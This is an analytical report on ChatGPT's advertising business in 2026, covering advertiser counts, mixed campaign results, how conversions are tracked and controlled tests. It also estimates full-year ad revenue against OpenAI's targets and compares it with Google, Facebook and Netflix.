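At the end of August, OpenAI said "tens of thousands" of advertisers were using the platform. MediaPost's *The AI Advertising Tipping Point* (2026) puts the number at more than 20,000 in early September and more than 60,000 about a month later. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced 100,000 on October 21, up two thirds from October 7.

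The first of these articles projected more than 500,000 advertisers within a year, and the second, ten days later, projected more than a million, so these projections are not very reliable. Some of the growth came from opening new markets, and OpenAI can open each market only once. Companies could advertise only in the United States in April, but in 63 countries by September 24, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). The Shopify and HubSpot connections may also have helped.

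Outside firms counted far fewer advertisers over the summer. Sensor Tower found about 820 in July. Adthena found 7,378 in one week that month, according to PPC Land. Seer Interactive saw 3,697 on the prompts it tracks for clients.

Sensor Tower's low number is mostly a result of how it counts. It can count an advertiser only when someone on its panel of American Android users sees one of that advertiser's ads. Suppose the panel sees one in every 100,000 ads that ChatGPT shows. The chance of noticing an advertiser that has bought *n* impressions is then:

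1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

An advertiser with a million impressions is almost certain to appear in the panel's data, while one with 100,000 has a 63% chance and one with 9,000 has a 9% chance. The data therefore includes most of the big brands but misses most of the small businesses, which are the advertisers that Ads Manager brought in. It also misses companies that advertise only abroad, and about 40% of the advertisers Adthena found were outside the United States.

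Adthena's count has gaps too. In June, Adthena checked 169,560 results in the United Kingdom and found no ChatGPT ads, although PPC Land dates their launch there to June 6. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* provides a better check on OpenAI's claims. It cites about 5,805 websites with OpenAI's tracking pixel in mid-June and more than 2,000 new ones in the busiest week. At that pace, tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August is believable.

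None of these counts shows how much advertisers spend. Peter Jaffray, who runs the Canadian marketing agency Choice OMG, spent $415 on three campaigns in June, according to MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*. If 100,000 advertisers each spent that much, the total would be $41.5 million. OpenAI's figure for October also covers everyone who has run a campaign, including people who tried one and gave up.

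Average spending per advertiser seems to be falling as smaller businesses join. OpenAI's $1 billion run rate at the end of August is no more than $50,000 a year for each of its 20,000 or more advertisers. The $3 billion rate from around Cyber Monday is no more than $30,000 for each of 100,000. At $30,000 each, OpenAI would need about 3.3 million advertisers to earn $100 billion. It could also reach that total with fewer advertisers that spend more, but they will spend more only if the ads work.

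### What advertisers got for their money

In late August, several marketing agencies complained on LinkedIn that they didn't. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that the timing was awkward for OpenAI, which announced its $1 billion run rate a few days later.

Jaffray spent $415 and got nearly 9,000 impressions and 60 clicks, at about $7 per click, but no interested buyers. Nicholas Verity of Cleverly, an agency that finds sales leads for other businesses, also got no conversions. OpenAI reported 57 clicks on Verity's campaign, but Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits. Verity concluded that either OpenAI's numbers were unreliable or OpenAI had counted some users twice, and stopped the campaign. Other agency owners described similar problems in the comments, and one said clients should treat spending on ChatGPT as a research budget.

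These campaigns were too small to show much about conversions. Lapis' *What Is a Good Conversion Rate for ChatGPT Ads in 2026?* cites projections by the marketing firm First Page Sage that, in 12 of 17 industries, 1.5% to 3.7% of clicks lead to a conversion. At those rates, a campaign with 60 clicks would produce no conversions 10% to 40% of the time, so Jaffray and Verity may have been unlucky.

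Two larger tests are harder to explain that way. SE Ranking bought 1,263 clicks in June for its own software and got almost no sign-ups. Even a 1.5% sign-up rate would have produced about 19. The marketing agency Workshop Digital got about 700 clicks and no qualified leads, according to its *ChatGPT Ads*. A qualified lead is harder to get than a sign-up, but 700 clicks should normally produce a few.

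Both companies sell to other businesses, and SE Ranking suggests that many of its likely customers use paid plans without ads. It thinks ChatGPT may currently suit consumer products and online shops better. This would be a problem for OpenAI if it lasted, because business software alone accounted for more than a fifth of the ads Seer Interactive saw, and these early advertisers may have the least reason to stay.

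One of OpenAI's own success stories, *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, describes a company of this kind, which sells chat and video tools to software developers. Between June and August, Stream spent about $10,000 on ChatGPT ads and about the same on each of several other channels. It earned back roughly twice what it spent on ChatGPT. Stream also found that more than 70% of clicks on its ChatGPT ads became visits to its website, compared with less than 10% on the other channels.

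If fewer than one click in ten on the other channels reached the website, those channels were unusually bad or badly tracked, so beating them doesn't mean much. The story doesn't name the channels, so it's unclear whether Stream's result is relevant to Google search.

OpenAI's best-known example, an unnamed online retailer with a threefold return, did better than Stream but may not have made a profit. At that return, a shop that keeps 30 cents of every dollar in sales after paying for its goods would get back 90 cents for each dollar it spent on ads, a loss of 10 cents. The ads might still be worthwhile if the buyers were new and came back.

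A threefold return also looks unusual. In the October 2026 working paper that Rijo describes, Kaiser and Schulze found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad earned online shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. At $0.89 a visit, a shop would get a threefold return only if it paid no more than about 30 cents a click, but the largest account with public figures paid $1.72. The retailer must have bought very cheap clicks or sold much more per visit than most shops do.

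Sebastian Bonnet of the agency Impressive was more positive. He said in June that clients expect clear data on sales, and that OpenAI's new tools let agencies make a proper case for ChatGPT ads instead of calling them an interesting test. The headline of the AdNews article that quotes him, *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*, is an overstatement. OpenAI had given advertisers a way to count sales that followed an ad, which is only part of what they need to know.

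### How OpenAI traces a purchase to an ad

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about light family tents on Monday, clicks a camping shop's ad, looks around and leaves. On Friday they go back to the shop and buy a tent.

OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how the company connects the two events. When the user clicks, OpenAI adds a code to the end of the shop's web address. The pixel on the shop's website saves the code in a cookie, a small file in the user's browser. When the user pays on Friday, the pixel sends OpenAI the code and a record of the purchase, and OpenAI matches the purchase to Monday's click. If the purchase came within the account's time limit, Ads Manager counts a conversion. PPC Land describes a screenshot showing a 30-day limit.

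The code is sometimes missing, for example when the customer buys on a different device. OpenAI can then try to match contact details from the shop's order form, which the pixel scrambles before sending. For purchases it can't match, OpenAI may use the pattern of other sales to estimate how many came from its ads. Advertisers can't tell how much of the reported total is an estimate, because OpenAI doesn't publish that.

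OpenAI is more careful about counting purchases by people who see an ad but don't click it. Since August it has shown some advertisers how many of these people bought something within a day, but it leaves those purchases out of the main conversion total and doesn't use them to set bids or bills.

Ads Manager and a shop's own analytics can disagree without either being wrong. They may use different time limits or time zones, and some visitors refuse cookies. Refused cookies could explain some of Verity's missing visits, as could people who clicked by mistake and left before the page loaded. OpenAI also sends automated programs to check the pages that ads link to, and outside analytics may record these as paid visits. That would make Google's count too high, so it can't explain Verity's figures. It might explain why another agency owner in the same discussion found mismatches in both directions.

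Even perfect tracking would show only that the purchase came after the click. The customer may already have chosen the tent and would have bought it without the ad. This is a particular risk in ChatGPT, which shows ads to people who are already asking about the product. The customer may also have clicked one of the shop's Google ads on Friday. Google can then claim the same sale, and the shop's reports will count it twice.

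Tracking can miss sales too. Someone might notice the shop's name under an answer, not click the ad, then search for the shop the next day and buy something. The main conversion total would not attribute that sale to ChatGPT. So the total may be too high or too low, and the shop can't tell which from Ads Manager.

### What a controlled test would show

To find out what the ads caused, the shop needs to know what would have happened without them. It can run ads in randomly chosen regions and compare sales there with sales in regions without ads.

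Say the shop spends $10,000 on ads in half its regions, which normally sell as much as the other half. Ads Manager credits the ads with $30,000 in sales, or $3 for every dollar spent. During the test, sales are $212,000 in the regions with ads and $200,000 in the others. The ads therefore caused about $12,000 in sales, or $1.20 for every dollar spent. The other $18,000 credited to the ads came from people who would have bought anyway.

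Gaps like this are common on other platforms. WorkMagic's *How Branch increased revenue from Meta ads by 113% with incrementality-based attribution* reports that Meta credited its ads with 25% of a furniture company's sales, while a controlled test put the figure at 12%. Google claimed 23% for Performance Max, and the test found 18%. BlueAlpha describes a regional test in which ads on the mobile network AppLovin produced no extra sales, although AppLovin had reported a return of 4.77 times the spending. The problem is real, though both firms sell this kind of testing and naturally pick striking cases.

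The Meta and Google results also show why it's risky to compare the returns that different platforms report. Meta's figure was about twice the true one, while Google's was only 28% too high. If OpenAI overstated its sales as much as Meta did in that test, the retailer's threefold return would really be about 1.4. If it overstated them as much as Google did, the return would be about 2.3.

Small advertisers can't easily find out whether their ads raised sales. In the example above, the ads raised sales by 6%. If sales in similar regions often differ by 5% by chance, the shop couldn't be sure that the ads had any effect. It would have to spend more or run the test for longer, and a business trying ChatGPT ads with a few hundred dollars won't do either.

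### The tests so far

OpenAI said in October that it was working on regional experiments with the measurement firms Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. It also published some early findings from its partners, which *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes.

In the best-known example, the measurement company DoubleVerify reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer it traced to ChatGPT ads than it usually pays through search ads. This comparison relies on the kind of tracking described above. In *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says*, Rijo (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't give the spending, dates or number of customers, and that only a proper test could show whether those customers would have signed up anyway.

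Another partner found that 93% of the people who reached the bag maker Portland Leather through ChatGPT ads were new visitors. This is mildly encouraging, because new visitors are less likely than regular customers to have come without the ad, but it doesn't show how many of them bought a bag.

INCRMNTAL, a firm that estimates how many sales each type of ad causes, published the most detailed comparison with search. Over 30 days in the spring, it studied advertisers that were buying ads from both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI scored 91 and Google 101 on INCRMNTAL's index of the cost of each extra action the ads caused, so each extra action cost about 10% less with ChatGPT ads.

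ChatGPT looked much worse on ordinary tracking. An early step such as installing an app cost $142.68 through ChatGPT and $38.76 through search. INCRMNTAL attributes the difference to people from ChatGPT being much more likely to go on and do what the advertiser wanted. This is the strongest support so far for OpenAI's claim that its users arrive knowing what they need.

INCRMNTAL's numbers are still weak evidence. The advertisers had spent only about $1 million on ChatGPT, compared with $27 million on Google, and INCRMNTAL describes a statistical estimate, not an experiment in which some people or regions saw no ads. The company sells measurement to advertisers, and OpenAI later named it as a partner. Social media ads scored 42 on the same index, less than half the cost of ChatGPT or Google ads, so an advertiser who trusted these numbers would move money from Google to Instagram before trying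 ChatGPT.

The closest thing to a controlled test of ChatGPT ads is WorkMagic's work for Dose, a wellness brand. WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in sales, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. So the ads very probably caused some sales that Dose wouldn't otherwise have made. But the published result doesn't include the size of the increase or what Dose spent, so a search advertiser can't tell whether ChatGPT would be a better place for the money.

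## What ChatGPT advertising has earned since February 2026

Each ad revenue figure OpenAI has given has been higher than the last, but all of them are annualized run rates. OpenAI hasn't published its ad revenue for any month or quarter, so comparing 2026 revenue with the $2.5 billion target means estimating it from the run rates.

### Four run rates in ten months

| Date | Annualized run rate | Equivalent revenue per day | Where ads ran |
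|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | $100 million | $0.3 million | United States |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $2.7 million | more than 40 countries |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $5.5 million | 89 countries |
| After Cyber Monday (November 30) | $3 billion | $8.2 million | 89 countries |

The March figure, from Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), covers only the United States because ads weren't yet running anywhere else. The later figures are worldwide. OpenAI said in August that advertisers outside the United States made up a growing share of revenue, but didn't say how large that share was.

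OpenAI also said that ads had reached the $1 billion rate in less than 200 days. August 31 was 203 days after the launch, so ads must have reached that rate slightly before the announcement. Rijo reports that Digiday equated the rate with about $83 million a month.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the two latest rates at an industry event in early December. EconoTimes, which reported her remarks, doesn't specify the period used to calculate the $3 billion figure. If OpenAI annualized revenue from Cyber Monday alone, ads brought in about $8.2 million that day, $2.7 million more than on an ordinary day a few weeks earlier. Less than $3 million in extra sales could therefore add $1 billion to the run rate.

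Many of ChatGPT's advertisers are shops, so its ad revenue probably rises and falls with the shopping calendar. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* notes that run rates aren't much help when revenue fluctuates this way. The $2 billion rate is a better guide to the normal pace, though it may also include some early holiday spending.

ChatGPT had expanded to just over 40 countries when ads reached the $1 billion run rate, and it reached 89 in October. EconoTimes also mistakenly gives the October figure for the earlier date. The run rate and the number of countries doubled in the same months, so new markets probably account for some of the autumn's growth.

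Growth in the run rate has slowed in percentage terms but sped up in dollars. Between March and August, the run rate doubled about every seven weeks and rose by about $170 million a month. The next doubling took around eleven weeks, and the run rate rose by about $400 million a month from August until mid-November.

### An estimate of revenue for 2026

To turn run rates into revenue, take the average run rate over a period and multiply it by the fraction of the year that the period lasted:

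revenue = average run rate × days ÷ 365

This calculation requires assumptions about how revenue changed between the four figures. Both estimates below start from zero on February 9, when the pilot began, and put the $1 billion rate at August 31. Friar gave no date for the $2 billion rate, so both estimates assume November 15.

The high estimate joins the points with straight lines and assumes that ads kept earning at the $3 billion rate through December. After March, the low estimate assumes steady percentage growth, so more of the increase comes near the end of each period. It also assumes that Cyber Monday was a one-day spike and that revenue then returned to the $2 billion rate for the rest of the year.

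Between March 26 and August 31, for example, a straight line from $100 million to $1 billion has an average of $550 million. Over 158 days, that comes to $238 million. With steady percentage growth, the average is the increase divided by the natural logarithm of the growth multiple:

($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln(10) = $391 million

Over the same 158 days, that comes to $169 million.

| Period | Days | Low estimate | High estimate |
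|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | 45 | $6 million | $6 million |
| March 26 to August 31 | 158 | $169 million | $238 million |
| August 31 to November 15 | 76 | $300 million | $312 million |
| November 15 to November 30 | 15 | $85 million | $103 million |
| December | 31 | $170 million | $255 million |
| Total | 325 | $730 million | $914 million |

ChatGPT ads will earn roughly $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion worldwide in 2026, according to this report's own estimate, not one from OpenAI or an outside forecaster. The ads had earned between $560 million and $660 million of that by the end of November.

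The exact dates change the total only slightly. If ads reached the $2 billion rate on November 1 instead, the total rises by between $20 million and $40 million. If the $1 billion rate applied to all of August rather than just its last few days, the total rises by about $40 million.

The total depends more on how revenue grew from month to month. If revenue barely moved until midsummer and then jumped, the total could be closer to $0.6 billion. If December turned out much better than Cyber Monday, it could reach $1 billion.

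Battelle estimated in early September that ads would bring in half a billion dollars in their first full year. That is about what they would have earned by the end of December if growth had stopped on August 31. This report's estimate is higher almost entirely because of growth in the autumn.

### Why OpenAI has missed its first target

OpenAI's $2.5 billion target is for revenue during 2026. Axios reported that the company expected to generate that amount "this year". A $3 billion annual run rate therefore doesn't mean that ads will meet the target. If ads had earned at that rate from the first day of the pilot, they would have brought in about $2.7 billion by December 31, but in March they were earning at a thirtieth of that rate.

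To reach its $2.5 billion target, OpenAI would need to earn almost $1.9 billion in December, an annualized rate of about $22 billion. The estimated total is 63% to 71% below the target.

In August, Elliott said in Emarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) that OpenAI was on course to miss its goals "by a country mile". He argued that a business only just reaching a $1 billion rate eight months into the year would find it "all but impossible" to earn $2.5 billion by the end. The article's headline was more optimistic, putting the 2026 target "within closer reach", and the article suggested that holiday spending might help. Elliott was right that OpenAI would miss its goals, even though ads then grew about as well as it could reasonably have hoped.

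The January forecasts from Guideline and Mahaney, made before the first ad appeared, were further off.

OpenAI could miss its first target and still come closer to the later ones than Emarketer expects. If ads kept earning at the $3 billion annual rate from December, they would bring in about $2.5 billion in the twelve months to the end of July 2027, seven months later than OpenAI planned. If the rest of its plan slipped by the same seven months, ads would earn around $70 billion in 2030. That would be well short of OpenAI's target, but still far more than Emarketer's US forecast makes plausible.

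### How Emarketer's forecast is holding up

Emarketer's forecast of $0.96 billion for 2026 covers all US chatbots, so testing it requires an estimate of what ChatGPT earned in the United States. The US share of ChatGPT's ad revenue must be high for the full year, because ads reached most other countries so late. The table below uses illustrative US shares. For simplicity, it applies each share to both the full year and the rate before the holidays, though the actual share had probably fallen by then.

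| US share of ChatGPT's ad revenue | US revenue in 2026 | US run rate before the holidays | Yearly growth from that rate to $5.41 billion in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.66–0.82 billion | $1.8 billion | 35% |
| 75% | $0.55–0.68 billion | $1.5 billion | 42% |
| 60% | $0.44–0.55 billion | $1.2 billion | 52% |

Emarketer's forecast for 2026 looks about right, if anything slightly high. If the US share is 75%, Copilot and Amazon's assistant would have to earn about $0.3 billion to $0.4 billion between them for the total to reach the forecast, and no public information shows whether they did.

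Emarketer's forecast of $5.41 billion requires average growth of 54% a year. At that pace, the US chatbot market would be about $1.5 billion in 2027. If 75% of ChatGPT's ad revenue came from the US, its American ads were already earning at that annual rate in mid-November and could match the 2027 figure without growing. Emarketer's forecast also allows for uneven growth. If most of the growth came early, the market could be as large as $1.92 billion in 2027, which is 28% above ChatGPT's US rate in this example.

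Emarketer's forecast was right for 2026 but now looks too low for 2027, and therefore probably for 2030 as well. Its 2030 figure would hold only if growth slowed sharply and soon. That could happen, because many of the companies behind the autumn's growth were trying ChatGPT ads for the first time, and the evidence on returns gives some of them good reason to stop. Spending by new advertisers can hide those departures in the revenue totals for a while, but not for four years.

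None of this makes OpenAI much more likely to reach its worldwide target. Even if the US market in 2030 were twice as large as Emarketer forecasts, it would be $10.8 billion, about a fifth of the $50 billion that Elliott believes OpenAI expects from the country.

### What 2027 would have to look like

OpenAI's target for 2027 is $11 billion in advertising revenue. In April, reaching that target meant multiplying revenue by 4.4, but from the estimate for 2026 it means multiplying it by 12 to 15.

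That comparison makes the task look slightly harder than it is. Most of the 2026 revenue came late in the year, so the business will start 2027 with revenue coming in at a much higher rate than its 2026 average. The table shows 2027 worldwide revenue for two starting rates, assuming steady percentage growth through the year.

| Growth in the run rate during 2027 | Revenue if it starts at $2 billion | Revenue if it starts at $3 billion |
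|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three months | $10.8 billion | $16.2 billion |
| Doubles every six months | $4.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Doubles once | $2.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Stays the same | $2 billion | $3 billion |

In the autumn, the run rate doubled in a little under three months. If it kept doubling every three months throughout 2027, even from the lower starting rate, it would end the year at $32 billion, and OpenAI would almost exactly meet its target.

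This is very unlikely. The doubling time has already grown from seven weeks to eleven, and each doubling has to add twice as much revenue as the last. The autumn's doubling added $1 billion to the run rate, and the last one of 2027 would have to add $16 billion. Expanding to more countries won't do much, because ads already run in 89. If the doubling time stretches to six months, OpenAI will earn $4 billion to $7 billion and miss its target by about the same percentage as in 2026, or somewhat less. Those earnings would be at least twice the maximum that Emarketer's forecast allows for the United States, though part of them would come from abroad.

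OpenAI's ad revenue would also have to grow faster through 2030 than the company planned in April. OpenAI had planned to multiply its ad revenue by an average of 2.5 each year. Starting from the estimate for 2026, that revenue would have to multiply by 3.2 to 3.4 each year.

### Google, Facebook and Netflix at the same stage

Google and Facebook are natural comparisons for OpenAI because both built large ad businesses on free products. Battelle finds that Google earned $169 million, adjusted for inflation, in the first year of AdWords, its search ad system. Facebook earned $80 million in the first year of news feed ads. ChatGPT has earned $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, which is four to five times Google's first-year figure and nine to eleven times Facebook's.

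But advertisers spent far less online then. Battelle writes that less than 5% of corporate marketing budgets went to digital channels in 2001 and about 6% in 2006, compared with more than 70% today. Multiplying each company's revenue by the growth in that share roughly adjusts for the difference.

| Company | First-year ad revenue | Growth in digital's share of budgets | Adjusted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
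| Google | $169 million | 14 times | $2.4 billion |
| Facebook | $80 million | about 12 times | $0.9 billion |
| ChatGPT | $730–914 million | – | $0.7–0.9 billion |

This comparison assumes that total marketing budgets have only kept up with inflation. If they have grown faster, the adjusted figures for Google and Facebook should be higher. On this measure, ChatGPT's start was about as strong as Facebook's and much weaker than Google's. OpenAI's target of $2.5 billion for 2026 would have required a start like Google's.

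ChatGPT's estimated ad revenue for 2026 is also small for the size of its audience. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users before it showed any ads, so the estimate comes to between 80 cents and a dollar per user. Facebook would have needed 80 million to 100 million users to earn that little per user, and it had far fewer when it started selling ads in the news feed. Google would have needed about 170 million to 210 million.

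However, most of ChatGPT's users couldn't see ads for much of the year. If three quarters of the revenue came from the United States, that share comes to about $6 for each of the roughly 100 million weekly users in the United States and Canada. This is a more respectable result for the first eleven months, but still well below the roughly $20 per user that Emarketer's forecast for 2030 implies.

Google's later growth is the best precedent for OpenAI's plan. Battelle calculates that OpenAI would fall $67 billion short of its $100 billion target if it matched the growth of Google's first five years. He starts from $0.5 billion, so Google's revenue must have multiplied by about 66 in four years.

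| Path | What it covers | Average yearly multiple, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Emarketer's forecast | all chatbots, US | 1.5 |
| Mahaney's $25 billion, from estimated 2026 revenue | ChatGPT, worldwide | 2.3–2.4 |
| Google's early growth | for comparison | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's target, from estimated 2026 revenue | ChatGPT, worldwide | 3.2–3.4 |

Battelle's calculation now looks too pessimistic because ads earned more in the autumn than he expected. If ad revenue grew from the higher 2026 estimate at a rate like Google's, OpenAI would earn $48 billion to $60 billion in 2030. That is only about half of its target, and OpenAI would have to grow that fast from a much larger starting point.

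OpenAI also faces stronger competitors than Google and Facebook did as they grew. Advertisers were then moving money out of print and television, a shift that Battelle argues is over. He says Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple now take 63% of digital ad spending. These companies sell to the same advertisers as OpenAI and can cut prices or improve their products to keep them.

Netflix, a more recent example, started selling ads on one of its plans in late 2022, in a market much like today's. In January, Martin Peers of The Information used it to argue that ad businesses take a long time to build. Emarketer projected that Netflix's ads would bring in $3.26 billion in the United States in 2026, about four times ChatGPT's worldwide ad revenue this year.

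2026 is Netflix's fourth full year of selling ads, and 2030 will be ChatGPT's. Emarketer expects all US chatbots together to earn about 1.7 times as much from ads in 2030 as it expects Netflix to earn in 2026. That seems low, because ChatGPT alone has far more users than Netflix has people watching ads. However, advertisers can run full video commercials on Netflix, while ChatGPT offers only a small card under an answer.

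### How much ads matter to OpenAI so far

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's total annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Ads made up 4% of that at their pre-holiday pace and 6% at their Cyber Monday pace.

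In September, several news outlets reported that OpenAI already had annualized revenue of $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure was calculated using rival Anthropic's accounting method, because investors had wanted a like-for-like comparison. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of certain partner sales.

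The other $70 billion figure is OpenAI's projection for its run rate at the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Linear growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would put the run rate at about $63 billion at the end of November. The actual figure was about 21% lower, which fits the reported shortfall against OpenAI's internal expectations.

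The gap of about $13 billion is more than four times the size of the whole ad business, even at its Cyber Monday pace. The ad business grew quickly in October and November, but the increase before the holidays was well under $1 billion, too small to show in a total rounded to "about $50 billion".

Quarterly revenue shows how much ads have grown. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Just Gave Investors Bad News on Eventual Profitability* gives OpenAI's total revenue for the first half of the year, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives it for the third quarter. The ad figures below split the 2026 estimate by quarter, and the fourth-quarter total assumes OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion.

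| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's total revenue | Estimated ad revenue | Share from ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $8 million | 0.1% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $56–97 million | 0.8–1.4% |
| Third | $10 billion | $206–238 million | 2.1–2.4% |
| Fourth | about $12.5 billion | $461–571 million | 3.7–4.6% |
| Year | about $35 billion | $730–914 million | 2.1–2.6% |

Total revenue for the year matches the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI has projected, according to EconoTimes. In the forecasts that The Information described in April, ads made up 8% of 2026 revenue, which implied a total of about $30 billion. OpenAI will probably beat that total despite the weak autumn, but fall far short of the forecast for ad revenue.

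Ads have also covered little of OpenAI's costs so far. Dina reports that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, roughly fifty times what ads brought in.
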